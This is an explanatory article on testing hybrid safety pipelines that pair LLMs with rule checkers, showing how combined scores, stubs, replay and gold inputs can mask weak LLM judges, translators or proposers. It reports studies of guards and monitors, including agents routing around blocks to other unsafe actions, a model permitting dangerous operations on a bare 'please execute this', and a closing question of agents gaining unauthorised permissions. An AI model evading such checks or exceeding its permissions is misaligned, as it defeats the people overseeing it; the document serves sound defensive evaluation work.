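# How end-to-end results for hybrid safety pipelines can hide a weak LLM component

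## Hybrid safety pipelines and how they are tested

A hybrid safety pipeline is a safety tool that combines a large language model (LLM) with deterministic rules, a solver or a proof checker. Companies place these tools around AI agents, which are LLMs that act through other software to do things like issue refunds, change bookings and send emails. Researchers also build them to check plans, code and insurance claims. An LLM can read text that a rule engine can't, such as a policy document or a complaint, but its answer to the same request may vary, whereas a rule engine's verdict doesn't. The combination is also called neurosymbolic, a term that *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) applies to software that joins neural generation to symbolic verification.

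The LLM component of a pipeline is the part whose output comes from a language model and can differ between runs on the same input. The symbolic component always returns the same output for the same input. LLM output varies because the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, but the output can change between runs even at temperature zero.

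Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a commercial pipeline of this kind in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a customer writes a rule in plain English, the service converts it to Cedar, a formal policy language, and a gateway checks each of the agent's requests against the converted rule. If a developer tests such a pipeline as one unit and reports a single score, that score can be high even when the LLM component fails often.

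### One refund, step by step

An LLM-based customer-service agent at an online shop might work under the written policy "no refund above $500 without a manager's approval". A second LLM turns the policy into a formal rule, and a checker tests each action the agent proposes against that rule. A third LLM judges requests that no rule covers.

An LLM translates the policy sentence before any customer arrives. It also receives a list of the agent's tools and the arguments each tool accepts. Translating a natural-language rule or claim into logic or code that a machine can check is called formalization. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through nearly the same sentence, in a language that extends Cedar with conditions on past events. The finished rule forbids any call to `issue_refund` with an amount over 500, unless the record shows that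 a supervisor approved that same charge within the last 30 minutes. AWS's service first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those the language cannot express, such as a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest. It translates the rest and runs a compiler on each result. If the compiler reports an error, the LLM receives the error message and can try again a limited number of times.

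A customer writes that a $750 espresso machine arrived broken. The agent proposes `issue_refund` with the amount 750 and the charge number. The checker sits between the agent and the payment tool, so no money moves yet. In AWS's version, "the model never touches enforcement" (InfoQ, 2026). The amount exceeds 500 and the record holds no approval, so the checker denies the call. The agent calls `request_approval`, a manager agrees, and the agent proposes the refund again. This time the record holds an approval for the same charge, so the refund goes out. Without the match on the charge number, an approval for one purchase would release the money for another.

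Even this simple rule depends on details that the sentence doesn't state. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the record covers only the current session, and that such a condition matches an earlier call only if some policy permitted that call. A shop that forgot to permit `request_approval` would therefore block every refund above $500, even those that had been approved.

The customer then asks for $800 in store credit for a different order. The agent has a separate tool for credit, which the rule does not mention. The checker can't decide whether store credit counts as a refund, because that is a question about meaning and there are no values to compare. AWS's engine would refuse any call that no rule permits, but the shop's pipeline passes the case to the judging LLM, which receives the written policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "refuse". If it returns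 "allow", the shop issues the $800 credit without a manager seeing the request. The rule settled one of the customer's two requests, so rule coverage (the share of test cases that the symbolic component settles without the LLM) is 50%. Real policies also leave many cases to a judge. *interwhen* (2026), which has an LLM write checking code from policy text, gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline that is hard to check reliably.

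### What an LLM error costs

The damage from an LLM error depends on the LLM's job. It can propose candidates that a checker accepts or rejects, translate text into formal rules, or judge and route cases. The policy engine that Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues built at Google, described in *Sapien* (2026), uses LLMs for all three. An agent proposes tool calls, another LLM writes a formal policy for the task, and a judge answers narrow yes/no questions that code cannot settle, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

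Proposing is the safest of these jobs, provided the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a candidate that breaks its rules. The checker will deny the unapproved $750 refund however many times the agent proposes it. A weak proposer instead reduces coverage, because the pipeline fails to finish tasks that it should. Thompson's framework for writing code works this way. An LLM generates a program, a deterministic guard tests it, and each rejection goes back to the LLM as feedback until a program passes or the retries run out. Across three coding tasks and 13 small models, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points with 1.2 to 2.1 times the compute, although that result covers only models that Thompson counted as qualified to follow instructions.

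The lost coverage can be severe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on agents that carry out transactions. The guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they turned to other unsafe routes. Coverage can also shrink without anyone noticing. According to *Grading the Graders* (2026), common verifiers can confirm the candidates an LLM proposes but cannot prove that the LLM missed none. If an LLM lists suspicious refunds and a checker confirms each entry, a refund left off the list is never checked.

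Translation errors are more dangerous because the checker checks against the translated rule. If that rule is wrong, even a sound checker will produce a valid proof of the wrong thing. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the formal rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The rule is still valid Cedar, whether a person or a model made the mistake. Units can cause the same problem. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 sends every refund above $5 to a manager.

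*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports serious errors by an LLM that compiled customer-service policies into rules for a deterministic gate. One clause told staff to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM turned it into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded conversations that had ended well. In a retail policy, the LLM turned an instruction to "authenticate the user" before anything else into a block on every tool, including the two that perform authentication.

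These rules lack semantic correctness, or agreement in meaning between a formalization and its source text, which is much harder to achieve than valid syntax. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language were semantically correct. Automatic analysis catches some of the errors. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows it flagging a refund rule that no request could satisfy, because the rule required the customer to be a Gold and a Platinum member at once. The same analysis cannot detect that a limit of 5,000 should have been 500. AWS's account of policy authoring acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and leaves that judgment to the person who owns the document. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* also recommends trying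 generated rules in a log-only mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. Tiffany and colleagues keep attackers' text away from their translating LLM by showing it only the user's request and the tool documentation, but they still have to assume that it translates the request accurately.

Nothing checks the LLM's decision when it acts as the judge, so wrongly allowing the $800 credit becomes a missed case and wrongly refusing it becomes a false alarm. Even so, the LLM can be the strongest part of the pipeline in this role. *AgentTrust* (2026), published in May, added an LLM judge as a second opinion on every action that its rules had not blocked. Missed attacks fell about tenfold, but false alarms increased. A June follow-up under the same name, *AgentTrust* (2026), mainly tested attacks that are dangerous because of their intent, not because they contain a recognizable string of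 text. Rules alone classified 48.1% of cases correctly, while four LLM judges classified 83.6% to 85.2% correctly.

A judge can also fail by not running. A fail-open design lets content pass unchecked when the guard errors or is unavailable. OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guardrail cannot run, for instance because of an invalid model name, the request continues and the guardrail returns a not-triggered result. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", and developers must switch on a strict mode to get an error instead. Symbolic rules can have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues point out that a prohibition silently lets a call through when the fact it depends on is missing, whereas a precondition blocks the call. For example, "Forbid refunds if the amount exceeds $500" would let through a call with no readable amount, while "permit refunds only if the amount is at most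 $500 or a manager has approved" would stop it.

### The test designs

A live end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline with real LLM calls and produces an end-to-end score based only on the final output. For example, a simulated customer demands $750, and the tester checks whether the money left the account. If the simulated customers are attackers who, for instance, forge approvals in their messages, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the harmful outcome occurs. An end-to-end score doesn't show which steps the pipeline took. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has eight requirements, including looking up the order and confirming eligibility before it moves any money. An agent could skip both steps and still refund the right amount.

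A stand-in test replaces a live LLM call with something else. The stand-in may be a stub (or mock), which is code that returns a fixed or scripted answer. It may be a replay of answers that an LLM gave earlier, as when Yu and colleagues ran their rules over stored conversations. Or it may be a gold input, which is a correct intermediate result that people have written or checked. An AWS toolkit example tests a refund rule without an agent by sending the rule a hand-typed request for $750 and checking for a denial.

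Gold inputs are easy to overlook in published experiments because the rest of the pipeline may run live. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an LLM drafted 45 rules for customer-service agents, people reviewed and corrected them, and the rules then stayed fixed during the experiment. The results measure enforcement of the corrected policy, so they don't measure how well the LLM translated it. In *Soteria* (2026), the researchers made corrections even later, repairing wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while they audited the results. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) shows how much such repairs can matter. In its insurance system, an LLM turns policy terms into logic and a theorem prover decides claims. On travel insurance, the system decided 72.94% of claims correctly with the LLM's own formalization and 87.17% after the researchers corrected it by hand.

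A component test measures one part by itself, on the inputs that part receives, and produces a component score. For the refund policy, a tester could give the translating LLM a hundred policy sentences and have people compare each resulting rule with its source sentence. The choice of inputs matters. *Grading the Graders* describes a verifier that got all 42 of its unit cases right and still failed in service, because the LLM it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

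An ablation removes or replaces one part of the pipeline and measures how the overall result changes, as the May *AgentTrust* paper did when it compared its rules with and without the judge. Repeated runs put the same cases through the pipeline several times and report the spread; *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran four trials for each of 164 airline and retail tasks. A small spread does not prove that a system is good, since Peer and Stabinger's uncorrected system scored 72.94% with no variation. A test on new cases uses examples that were not used to build the pipeline. *Think Before You Act* (2026) had an LLM write checking code, repaired the code using logs from training tasks, and then tested it on held-out airline tasks. On those tasks, false alarms fell from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct actions.

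These tests can miss a weak LLM component. Suppose the translating LLM writes $5,000 instead of $500 in one run out of ten. A test with a hand-written rule will never expose the error, and a single live run has a nine-in-ten chance of missing it. Even when the error occurs, a live run will miss it if nobody requests a refund between those two amounts. *Jev-Guard* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared two guards on an agent under attack. Neither guard let a violation through, but the agent also committed none without a guard, so the lack of violations could not be credited to either guard.

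## How a combined score can conceal a weak part

Simple arithmetic shows how much weakness an end-to-end score can hide when the LLM judges, proposes or translates.

### A judge behind strong rules

In a constructed test, the refund shop sends 1,000 unsafe actions through its pipeline. The rules block 900 and pass the other 100 to the judging LLM, which blocks only 30. The pipeline blocks 930 actions in total and scores 93%, even though the LLM missed 70 of the 100 unsafe actions it received. Replacing the LLM with a coin flip would block about 50 of those 100 and raise the score to about 95%.

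If the rules settle a share r of the unsafe actions, and the LLM catches a share q of the rest, the pipeline catches

r + (1 − r)q

The score can't fall below r even if the LLM catches nothing, and each extra point of q adds only 1 − r points. At r = 0.9, the score is 90% with a useless LLM judge and 100% with a perfect one.

Reliability engineers call this slope the Birnbaum importance of a part, which is the rate at which the reliability of the whole changes with the reliability of that part. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) calculates it for a system of three independent parts with reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 96%. If any one working part is enough, the system works 99.998% of the time, and losing the 95% part would lower that by about 0.04 percentage points. If all three parts must work, the system's reliability is only about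 90%, and a one-point drop in any part lowers it by more than 0.9 points. A judge that backs up strong rules is like a part with good backups, so its failures barely affect the total.

One score also cannot determine two unknowns, here the share of actions the rules settle (r) and the LLM judge's accuracy on the rest (q). A result of 93% fits r = 0.9 and q = 0.3, but it also fits weak rules and a strong judge, with r = 0.3 and q = 0.9. A tester who logs which part settled each action knows r and can solve for q. Even then, if r is 0.9, only 100 of the 1,000 actions test the LLM, and a one-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in q.

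A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A judge that refuses every request has q = 1 and gives the pipeline a perfect catch rate. The judge in the May *AgentTrust* paper had a high catch rate, but it raised the false alarm rate from 2.1% to 4.8% and lowered overall accuracy from 95.4% to 90.5%.

### The same judge on different cases

The value of r depends on the test cases as well as the rules. If the rules settle only half of the unsafe actions, the pipeline scores 65% with the q = 0.3 judge. The table shows the same calculation for four constructed judges.

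| Share of leftover unsafe actions the LLM catches | Rules settle 90% | Rules settle 50% | Rules settle none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 93% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% (coin flip) | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the rules correctly settle 90% of cases, a pipeline whose judge catches 90% of the rest scores only six points higher than one whose judge catches 30%. If the rules settle half, the gap is 30 points. The judge's own catch rate matters for security because an attacker who has worked out the rules can send only actions that they don't cover.

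The two test sets in the June *AgentTrust* paper show how much an LLM's measured contribution can depend on the choice of cases. On a set of 630 actions, rules alone classified 95.4% correctly, and adding a judge that intervened only when it was confident raised this to 98.3%. That gain of about three points could lead a developer to undervalue the LLM, because LLM judges beat the rules by more than 35 points on the paper's corpus of mainly intent-dependent attacks. Adding a set of hand-written cloud rules did little to close that gap. It raised accuracy on the corpus from 48% to 56%, but accuracy in three intent-dependent categories stayed at 29%, 50% and 59%.

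The value of q also depends on the cases, because the LLM receives only the actions that the rules don't block, and those may be unusually hard to catch. Suppose a tester gives the LLM all 1,000 unsafe actions directly and it catches 800. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the formula gives a pipeline catch rate of 98%, or 20 missed actions. But the 800 might consist of 770 of the 900 actions that the rules block and only 30 of the 100 that they don't, in which case the pipeline would miss 70.

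The formula needs no independence assumption as long as the tester measures q on the leftover cases. If q comes from a test on all cases, the formula works only if the LLM does equally well on the cases the rules settle and the leftover cases. A developer who adds rules for the easy cases can lower q without changing the LLM.

### A proposer with retries

Retries can make a weak proposer look strong. In a constructed example, an LLM drafts a plan for resolving a complaint, and a sound checker accepts each draft with probability p = 0.3. The pipeline allows eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%, so the pipeline completes 94% of its tasks. For n attempts the completion rate is

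1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coding benchmarks report the same kind of quantity, called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the metric to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an early coding model, and says that the standard estimate assumes independent draws for the same prompt. Using the formula with one average p also assumes that every task is equally hard.

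Suppose instead that the LLM always succeeds on 30% of tasks and never on the other 70%. Its first-attempt success rate is still 30%, but retries add nothing, so the completion rate stays at 30% however many attempts it makes. If the LLM has a 50% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its average is again 30%, but eight attempts complete 78%. The same first-attempt score can therefore lead to a completion rate of 94%, 78% or 30% after eight attempts.

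In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that applying the formula to an average success rate gives an upper bound on the completion rate. A pipeline reaches that bound only when success on one attempt doesn't help predict success on the next. When tasks differ in difficulty, the easy ones soon succeed and need no more retries, while the hard ones keep failing. As the number of attempts grows, the completion rate approaches the share of tasks that the model can ever solve. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) likewise concludes that replacing varied difficulty with its average gives optimistic results for repeated security assessments, even if the attempts at each task are independent.

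Actual LLMs can be closer to the all-or-nothing case than to the equal-chance one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all five runs on about 7.5% of problems, but it did so on 47.5%. Equal difficulty would also imply that it solved 99% of the problems at least once in five attempts, whereas the spread of difficulty fitted to its results implies about 71%. Retries might help more elsewhere, because the study used a low temperature (0.3) and its problems tended to be either easy or very hard for a given model.

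When the checker gives feedback, attempts are no longer independent, which helps because the next attempt starts with better information. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2023 system that fed test results back to GPT-4 and raised its success rate on a coding benchmark from 80% to 91%. But two independent attempts with an 80% chance each would have had a 96% chance of at least one success, so some failures evidently persisted despite the feedback.

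### When a hidden weakness does no harm

If a sound checker screens its answers, a weak proposer reduces coverage but not safety, and a fallback can restore the coverage. In the pipeline Kong and colleagues describe, either the checker accepts the proposer's answer or a conventional solver produces one. Their example uses a neural network (not an LLM) that solves 89.5% of Sudoku puzzles that have fewer given digits than its training puzzles. The solver handles the other 10.5%, so the pipeline gets every puzzle right.

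Even here, the perfect score conceals inefficiency. Kong and colleagues report that a neural network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a fast solver needs about 0.04 milliseconds for the hardest ones, so the pipeline would be faster without the network. At the refund shop, which has no solver to fall back on, a weak proposer also means extra LLM calls. With up to eight independent attempts allowed, an LLM with p = 0.3 makes 3.1 attempts per task on average, and one with p = 0.9 makes 1.1. Logging the number of attempts reveals this difference.

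If the checker sometimes accepts a bad proposal, each retry is another chance for it to do so. Suppose the shop's checker accepts every good draft and 5% of the bad ones. With p = 0.3, a single attempt ends in a wrongly accepted draft 3.5% of the time. With up to eight attempts, this rises to 10%. The acceptance rate also rises to 96%, two points higher than with the sound checker, so a developer who counted accepted drafts would see an improvement.

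### A translator whose mistakes still give the right verdict

A sound checker offers no such protection against a bad translation. In a constructed test, an LLM translates 100 policy sentences and gets 70 right. The tester then puts one yes/no question to each rule, such as whether a certain refund may go out. The 70 correct rules all give the right verdict. If the 30 wrong rules give the right verdict half of the time, they add another 15, and verdict accuracy is 85%. With t as the share of correct translations and a as the rate at which wrong ones still agree with the right verdict, the score is

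t + (1 − t)a

A wrong rule often agrees with the correct one more than half the time. For example, if 4% of a shop's requests fall between $500 and $5,000, a rule that mistakenly sets the limit at $5,000 instead of $500 agrees with the correct rule on 96% of requests. If all the LLM's mistakes were of this kind, the pipeline would score 99% with an LLM that translates 70% of rules correctly, and 97% with one that translates 30% correctly.

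Extra test questions help only if they separate the wrong rule from the right one. A tester drawing requests at random would need 17 for an even chance of exposing the $5,000 limit, but a single unapproved request for $750 would expose it. Researchers in language understanding met this problem well before LLMs. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) studied programs that answer questions about tables. When asked where the last first-place finish occurred, a correct program finds the last row with a first place and returns "Thailand". A wrong program returns the same answer because it looks for the longest time, which happens to be in that row. Pasupat and Liang changed the tables, collected new answers from people, and ruled out 92.1% of the programs that had been right for the wrong reason.

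A solver's verdict can carry even less information than a refund decision. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) considers solvers that report only whether a set of conditions can all be true together. "Greater than 500" and "less than 500" are each possible, so a solver returns the same verdict for both, even though they mean opposite things. The paper proves that a score based on the verdict alone does no better than chance at telling a correct translation from a wrong one with the same verdict, because identical verdicts must receive identical scores. In the paper's main test set, 260 of the 950 LLM translations had the expected verdict but the wrong meaning. The proof does not apply to methods that also use the translation and its source text.

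Hidden errors can be expensive. The shop would pay every unapproved refund between $500 and $5,000. Retries would not help, because the checker would return the same wrong verdict each time. If customers learned about the gap and began requesting refunds in that range, the rule's agreement with the written policy would fall from 96% towards zero, even though neither the LLM nor the rule had changed.

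Instead of using verdicts, a tester could have another LLM compare each translation with its source sentence, but that judge's errors also distort the score. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) works out the effect for translations of mathematical statements, using s for the share of translations that are faithful, f for the share of faithful translations that the judge wrongly rejects, and m for the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The judge accepts a share of m + (1 − f − m)s. With both error rates at 10%, a translator that is right 99% of the time scores only 89%, so the test makes a strong LLM look worse than it is. Rejections also become less reliable as the translator improves. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of rejections point to real errors, but if 1% are wrong, only 8% do.

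### When parts fail together

Developers often add a second LLM to catch the first one's mistakes. If each fails on 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether such failures are independent in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, in which one LLM agent handed its work to another and fixed code scored the results. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. At that rate, two LLMs that each fail on 10% of cases would both fail on about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from a different company did not weaken it significantly further.

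*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that LLM agents often share training data and tend to fail in correlated ways. The shared data may partly explain the correlated failures. Shared inputs are another cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that copies of the last agent in a chain cannot correct an error that they all receive from an earlier stage. For example, three judges that read the same mistranslated refund rule may all approve the same wrong refund.

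Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of parts unless there is evidence of independence. The advice also matters when every part has to be right. Suppose the shop's policy has ten sentences and the LLM translates each correctly with probability 0.7. Multiplication gives a 3% chance that the whole policy is right. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 70%, and if they are spread out as widely as possible, it is zero. The ten component scores alone cannot narrow that range. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed a similar range by measuring how often parts succeed and fail together. On data from a four-stage pipeline, increasing the number of these measurements from ten to fourteen raised the reliability they could guarantee from 25% to 41%.

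## Tests in which something else stands in for the LLM

All of these calculations need a measurement of the LLM itself, such as how often it catches an unsafe action or fails at the same time as another part. A test that replaces the LLM with something else can't provide that measurement. Such tests are still useful because a stand-in is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it exposes bugs in the code around the LLM. But the result is misleading if a developer reads it as a score for the whole pipeline.

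### What each stand-in holds fixed

Suppose the refund shop tests its pipeline with a stub that always answers "refuse" in place of the LLM that judges requests no rule covers. The test would show whether the pipeline sends uncovered requests to the stub, reads the answer correctly and stops the payment, but not whether the LLM would have refused. The stub sets q to 1 in the formula r + (1 − r)q, so the test gives a perfect catch rate whichever LLM the shop later installs.

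A stub can also follow a longer script, such as the steps in the $750 refund. This tests whether the checker handles that sequence properly, but a live LLM might instead repeat the denied call, offer store credit, or return text that the pipeline can't parse.

Replay can include mistakes that nobody would have thought to script, but the recorded answers come from one model, one prompt and one date. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared LLMs with a rule engine at deciding eligibility. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on construction insurance rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same model name, prompt and test code. Replaying the March answers in April would have understated the model's accuracy, or overstated it if the model had got worse. Replay also hides variation between runs, because it returns the same answers every time.

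A recorded conversation also cannot change in response to a new rule. If the rule blocks a $750 refund that the recorded agent issued, the rest of the recording still comes from a conversation in which the customer got the money. The stored conversations that Yu and colleagues used could therefore show which legitimate calls a bad rule would refuse, but not what an agent would do after the refusal.

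With gold inputs, such as a correct formal rule for every sentence of the refund policy, the share of correct translations, t, is 1. The test then measures how well the rest of the pipeline would perform with a perfect translator, which is usually an upper limit on the real pipeline's performance.

| Stand-in | What it fixes | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | An answer the tester chose | The surrounding code handles that answer | How often the LLM gives it |
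| Scripted agent | A sequence of actions | The checker treats that sequence correctly | What an LLM would attempt, and how it would react to a block |
| Replay | Answers one model gave earlier | The other parts handle those answers | Newer models, new prompts and conversations that take a different turn |
| Gold input | A correct intermediate result | The later parts work on correct input | How often the LLM produces correct input |

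### The case for mocks

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) draw on projects at BMW and AWS to argue for mocks. Developers usually test agents as a user would, by talking to the whole system and judging its replies. Such tests are slow and expensive, need a person or another LLM to grade the answers, and don't show which part failed. A mocked LLM answers immediately and uses no paid tokens. The test software records the agent's steps in a log called a trace and automatically compares them with the expected steps.

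Mocks can also create a particular situation on demand. One of the BMW agents helps drivers with their cars, and a tester might want to check whether it books winter tires correctly after diagnosing the vehicle. A live LLM might take the conversation elsewhere before the driver asks for tires, so the test scripts the greeting, the diagnosis and the first replies, then switches to a live LLM for the tire request. The test passes if the agent calls the booking tool with the right appointment and reason. This tests the live LLM, but only at one point in one conversation.

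In a second project, an agent looks for the causes of failures in cloud systems. The engineers can mock the tools and keep the LLM live. The mocked tools return data that point to a changed network rule, and the tester checks whether the LLM identifies it. The result still depends on the LLM's reasoning, without anyone having to break a real cloud account. A developer who sees "mock" in a test report therefore needs to check which part the mock replaced.

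Kohl and colleagues recommend many lightweight tests of single components, fewer tests of how components interact, and a small number of end-to-end tests of the complete agent. They use the mocked LLM mainly for the interaction tests, and they warn that a test that mocks every component shows little about how the components work together. Their evidence that the approach saves time and catches defects earlier is qualitative, and they say that measuring the benefit would take a large comparative study. They report that the tests of the driver agent covered 96% of its code, but code coverage is only the share of the program that ran during testing, and a mocked LLM can trigger a line of code as well as a real one can.

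For some questions, a scripted request is better than a live LLM. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes four implementation defects that a benchmark found after design review had missed them. Two of them did not show up in the overall metrics, because one made the system look stricter than intended and the other looked like another passing case. The tests that exposed these two destroyed a decoy file and reused an approval that had already been used. The refund shop should run the reuse test too, because an approval for one $750 refund must not release the money twice. A live agent might never try to reuse an approval, so even many live runs without a failure would be weak evidence that the system blocks it.

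The same paper illustrates why a stub can't represent LLMs in general. When only a prompt governed the agent, one model treated "please execute this" as sufficient authorization and permitted every dangerous operation. Two other models were too strict and required confirmation for some legitimate operations. An obedient stub resembles the first model and a cautious one resembles the other two, but testing with either stub doesn't show which kind of model the shop is about to install.

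A stub may not do what its author intended. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined mocks and stubs that LLMs wrote for ordinary software, not as replacements for LLM calls. When an LLM wrote the tests without running them, wrong stub behavior accounted for 71% of the faults in Java test suites that ran successfully, and 69% in Python ones. Some stubs returned the same response for every input when they should have returned different responses for different inputs. In the refund pipeline, such a stub might refuse every request when it should allow small ones, and the tests would pass without reaching the code that pays a customer.

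### The same controls with a deterministic agent and a live LLM

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, tested the same controls with both a stand-in and a live LLM, so we can measure how misleading the stand-in results were. Their agents change engineering designs, such as the cooling plate of a battery, and software controls decide whether a change may enter the official design. The weaker set, B1+, keeps proposed changes separate and checks that designs and results are not out of date. The stronger set, B2, adds engineering rules that check, for example, whether the intended change happened and whether the evidence covers every requirement.

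The experiment used 24 task templates, of which eight were normal, eight had ambiguous requirements, and eight had a project state that drifted. Wang and colleagues ran each template three times under each set of controls, for 144 episodes. They did this once with a deterministic agent and once with a live LLM, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters and its reasoning mode off. Simulated tools carried out the actions in both cases.

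| Result out of 72 episodes | Deterministic agent, B1+ | Deterministic agent, B2 | Live LLM, B1+ | Live LLM, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 42 | 69 | 52 | 54 |
| Unsafe change entered the design | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 3 | 4 | 18 |

The deterministic agent overstated B2's completion rate, which was 96% with that agent and 75% with the live LLM. It overstated B2's advantage over B1+ even more. B2 completed 27 more episodes than B1+ with the deterministic agent but only two more with the live LLM, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. B1+ completed ten more episodes with the live LLM than with the deterministic agent.

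Every normal episode succeeded in all four conditions, so all the differences come from the other 48. B2 completed 45 of those with the deterministic agent and 30 with the live LLM. In the drift episodes, the live LLM completed 17 of 24 under both sets of controls, so B2 lost the advantage it had there with the deterministic agent.

Two differences between the agents explain most of this, and both made B2 look better with the deterministic agent. First, the deterministic agent attempted more unsafe changes under B1+ (45, compared with the LLM's 28), which gave B2 more failures to prevent. Second, it used feedback better and recovered from almost every block. B2 stopped all 45 of its unsafe attempts, and only three episodes went unfinished. The live LLM made 64 unsafe attempts under B2, and 18 of its episodes reached the six-turn limit and were passed to a person.

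B2 still prevented unsafe outcomes when a live LLM replaced the deterministic agent, but it added far fewer completions. With the deterministic agent, moving from B1+ to B2 replaced 30 unsafe outcomes with 27 completions and three handovers. With the live LLM, it replaced 16 unsafe outcomes with two completions and 14 handovers. A company that mainly wants to keep unsafe changes out would still choose B2, but it would need far more staff to deal with handovers than it would expect from the deterministic test. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate what staff did after a handover. They also tested only one LLM in this experiment, and a stronger one might recover from blocks more often.

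The live LLM did match the stand-in in one respect, which was recovering from holds. B2 puts a change on hold when required evidence is missing, and the deterministic agent recovered from a hold in 12 episodes. The live LLM never did so in the main experiment, because it often supplied the relevant facts in its first attempt. Wang and colleagues then forced a hold at the start of eight more episodes and ran each episode twice under each set of controls. Under B2, the LLM recovered within two turns in all 14 runs where recovery was possible, and the other two runs correctly went to a person. All 16 runs under B1+ ended with an unsafe change. As in the winter-tire test, the researchers scripted the situation but left the LLM free to respond.

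### What the 64 blocks do not prove

B2 blocked all 64 unsafe attempts by the live LLM. Wang and colleagues caution that the test software and its rules define this result, and that nobody independently checked the safety of real designs. The count includes only attempts that the rules recognize as unsafe, so an unsafe attempt that the rules miss is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. With the mistaken $5,000 limit, the refund shop would also get a perfect score, because an unapproved $750 refund would not be counted.

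A separate experiment with the same LLM and real design tools shows that this can happen. The rules again blocked every attempt they flagged, 60 out of 60 with reasoning off and 15 out of 15 with it on. Another 49 changes entered the official design, and an audit script passed 48 of them. But for 18 of the 49, the bracket's record showed that the change had not preserved the mounting interface, and the script passed 17 of those. According to its records, one bracket had a hole that ran past the edge of the plate.

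The cause was a kind of stub inside the working pipeline. The code that passed information from the design tool to the rules always reported that the mounting interface matched, whatever the tool had recorded. The audit script also wrongly used the distance a hole had moved as its distance from the edge. Wang and colleagues later corrected the code and ran the 18 records through it again, without calling the LLM. The corrected version rejected all 18 and accepted a normal bracket. Replay was a good method here because the question was whether the rules would now receive the right facts about known designs.

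The real-tool experiment also produced a failure that would not appear in a stand-in test, because a scripted agent always returns a valid action. According to the completion script, the LLM completed 42 of 48 tasks with reasoning off and only seven with reasoning on. In 37 of the 41 tasks left unfinished with reasoning on, the model had returned reasoning but no action that the pipeline could execute, often because it had used up its output limit. A pipeline can therefore fail before its rules have anything to check. The two conditions also differed in how they shared computing time, so the results don't show that reasoning makes the model worse at engineering.

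In another small test with real tools, Wang and colleagues gave the LLM eight tasks, and it completed four. It ran out of turns on the other four, twice because it kept submitting designs that broke the rules and twice because required observations were missing. One success followed the path a scripted agent would normally take. The controls first held the design for lack of evidence and then rejected it. The LLM then rebuilt the design, and the new version passed.

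### Scripted plans with a live test beside them

Scripted agents are more informative when the claim concerns only the symbolic component. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime, the software layer through which an agent reaches files, networks and other programs. An agent on this runtime can install skills, write its own tools and start other agents. Zhang wanted to know whether an agent could use these abilities to gain permissions nobody had given it.

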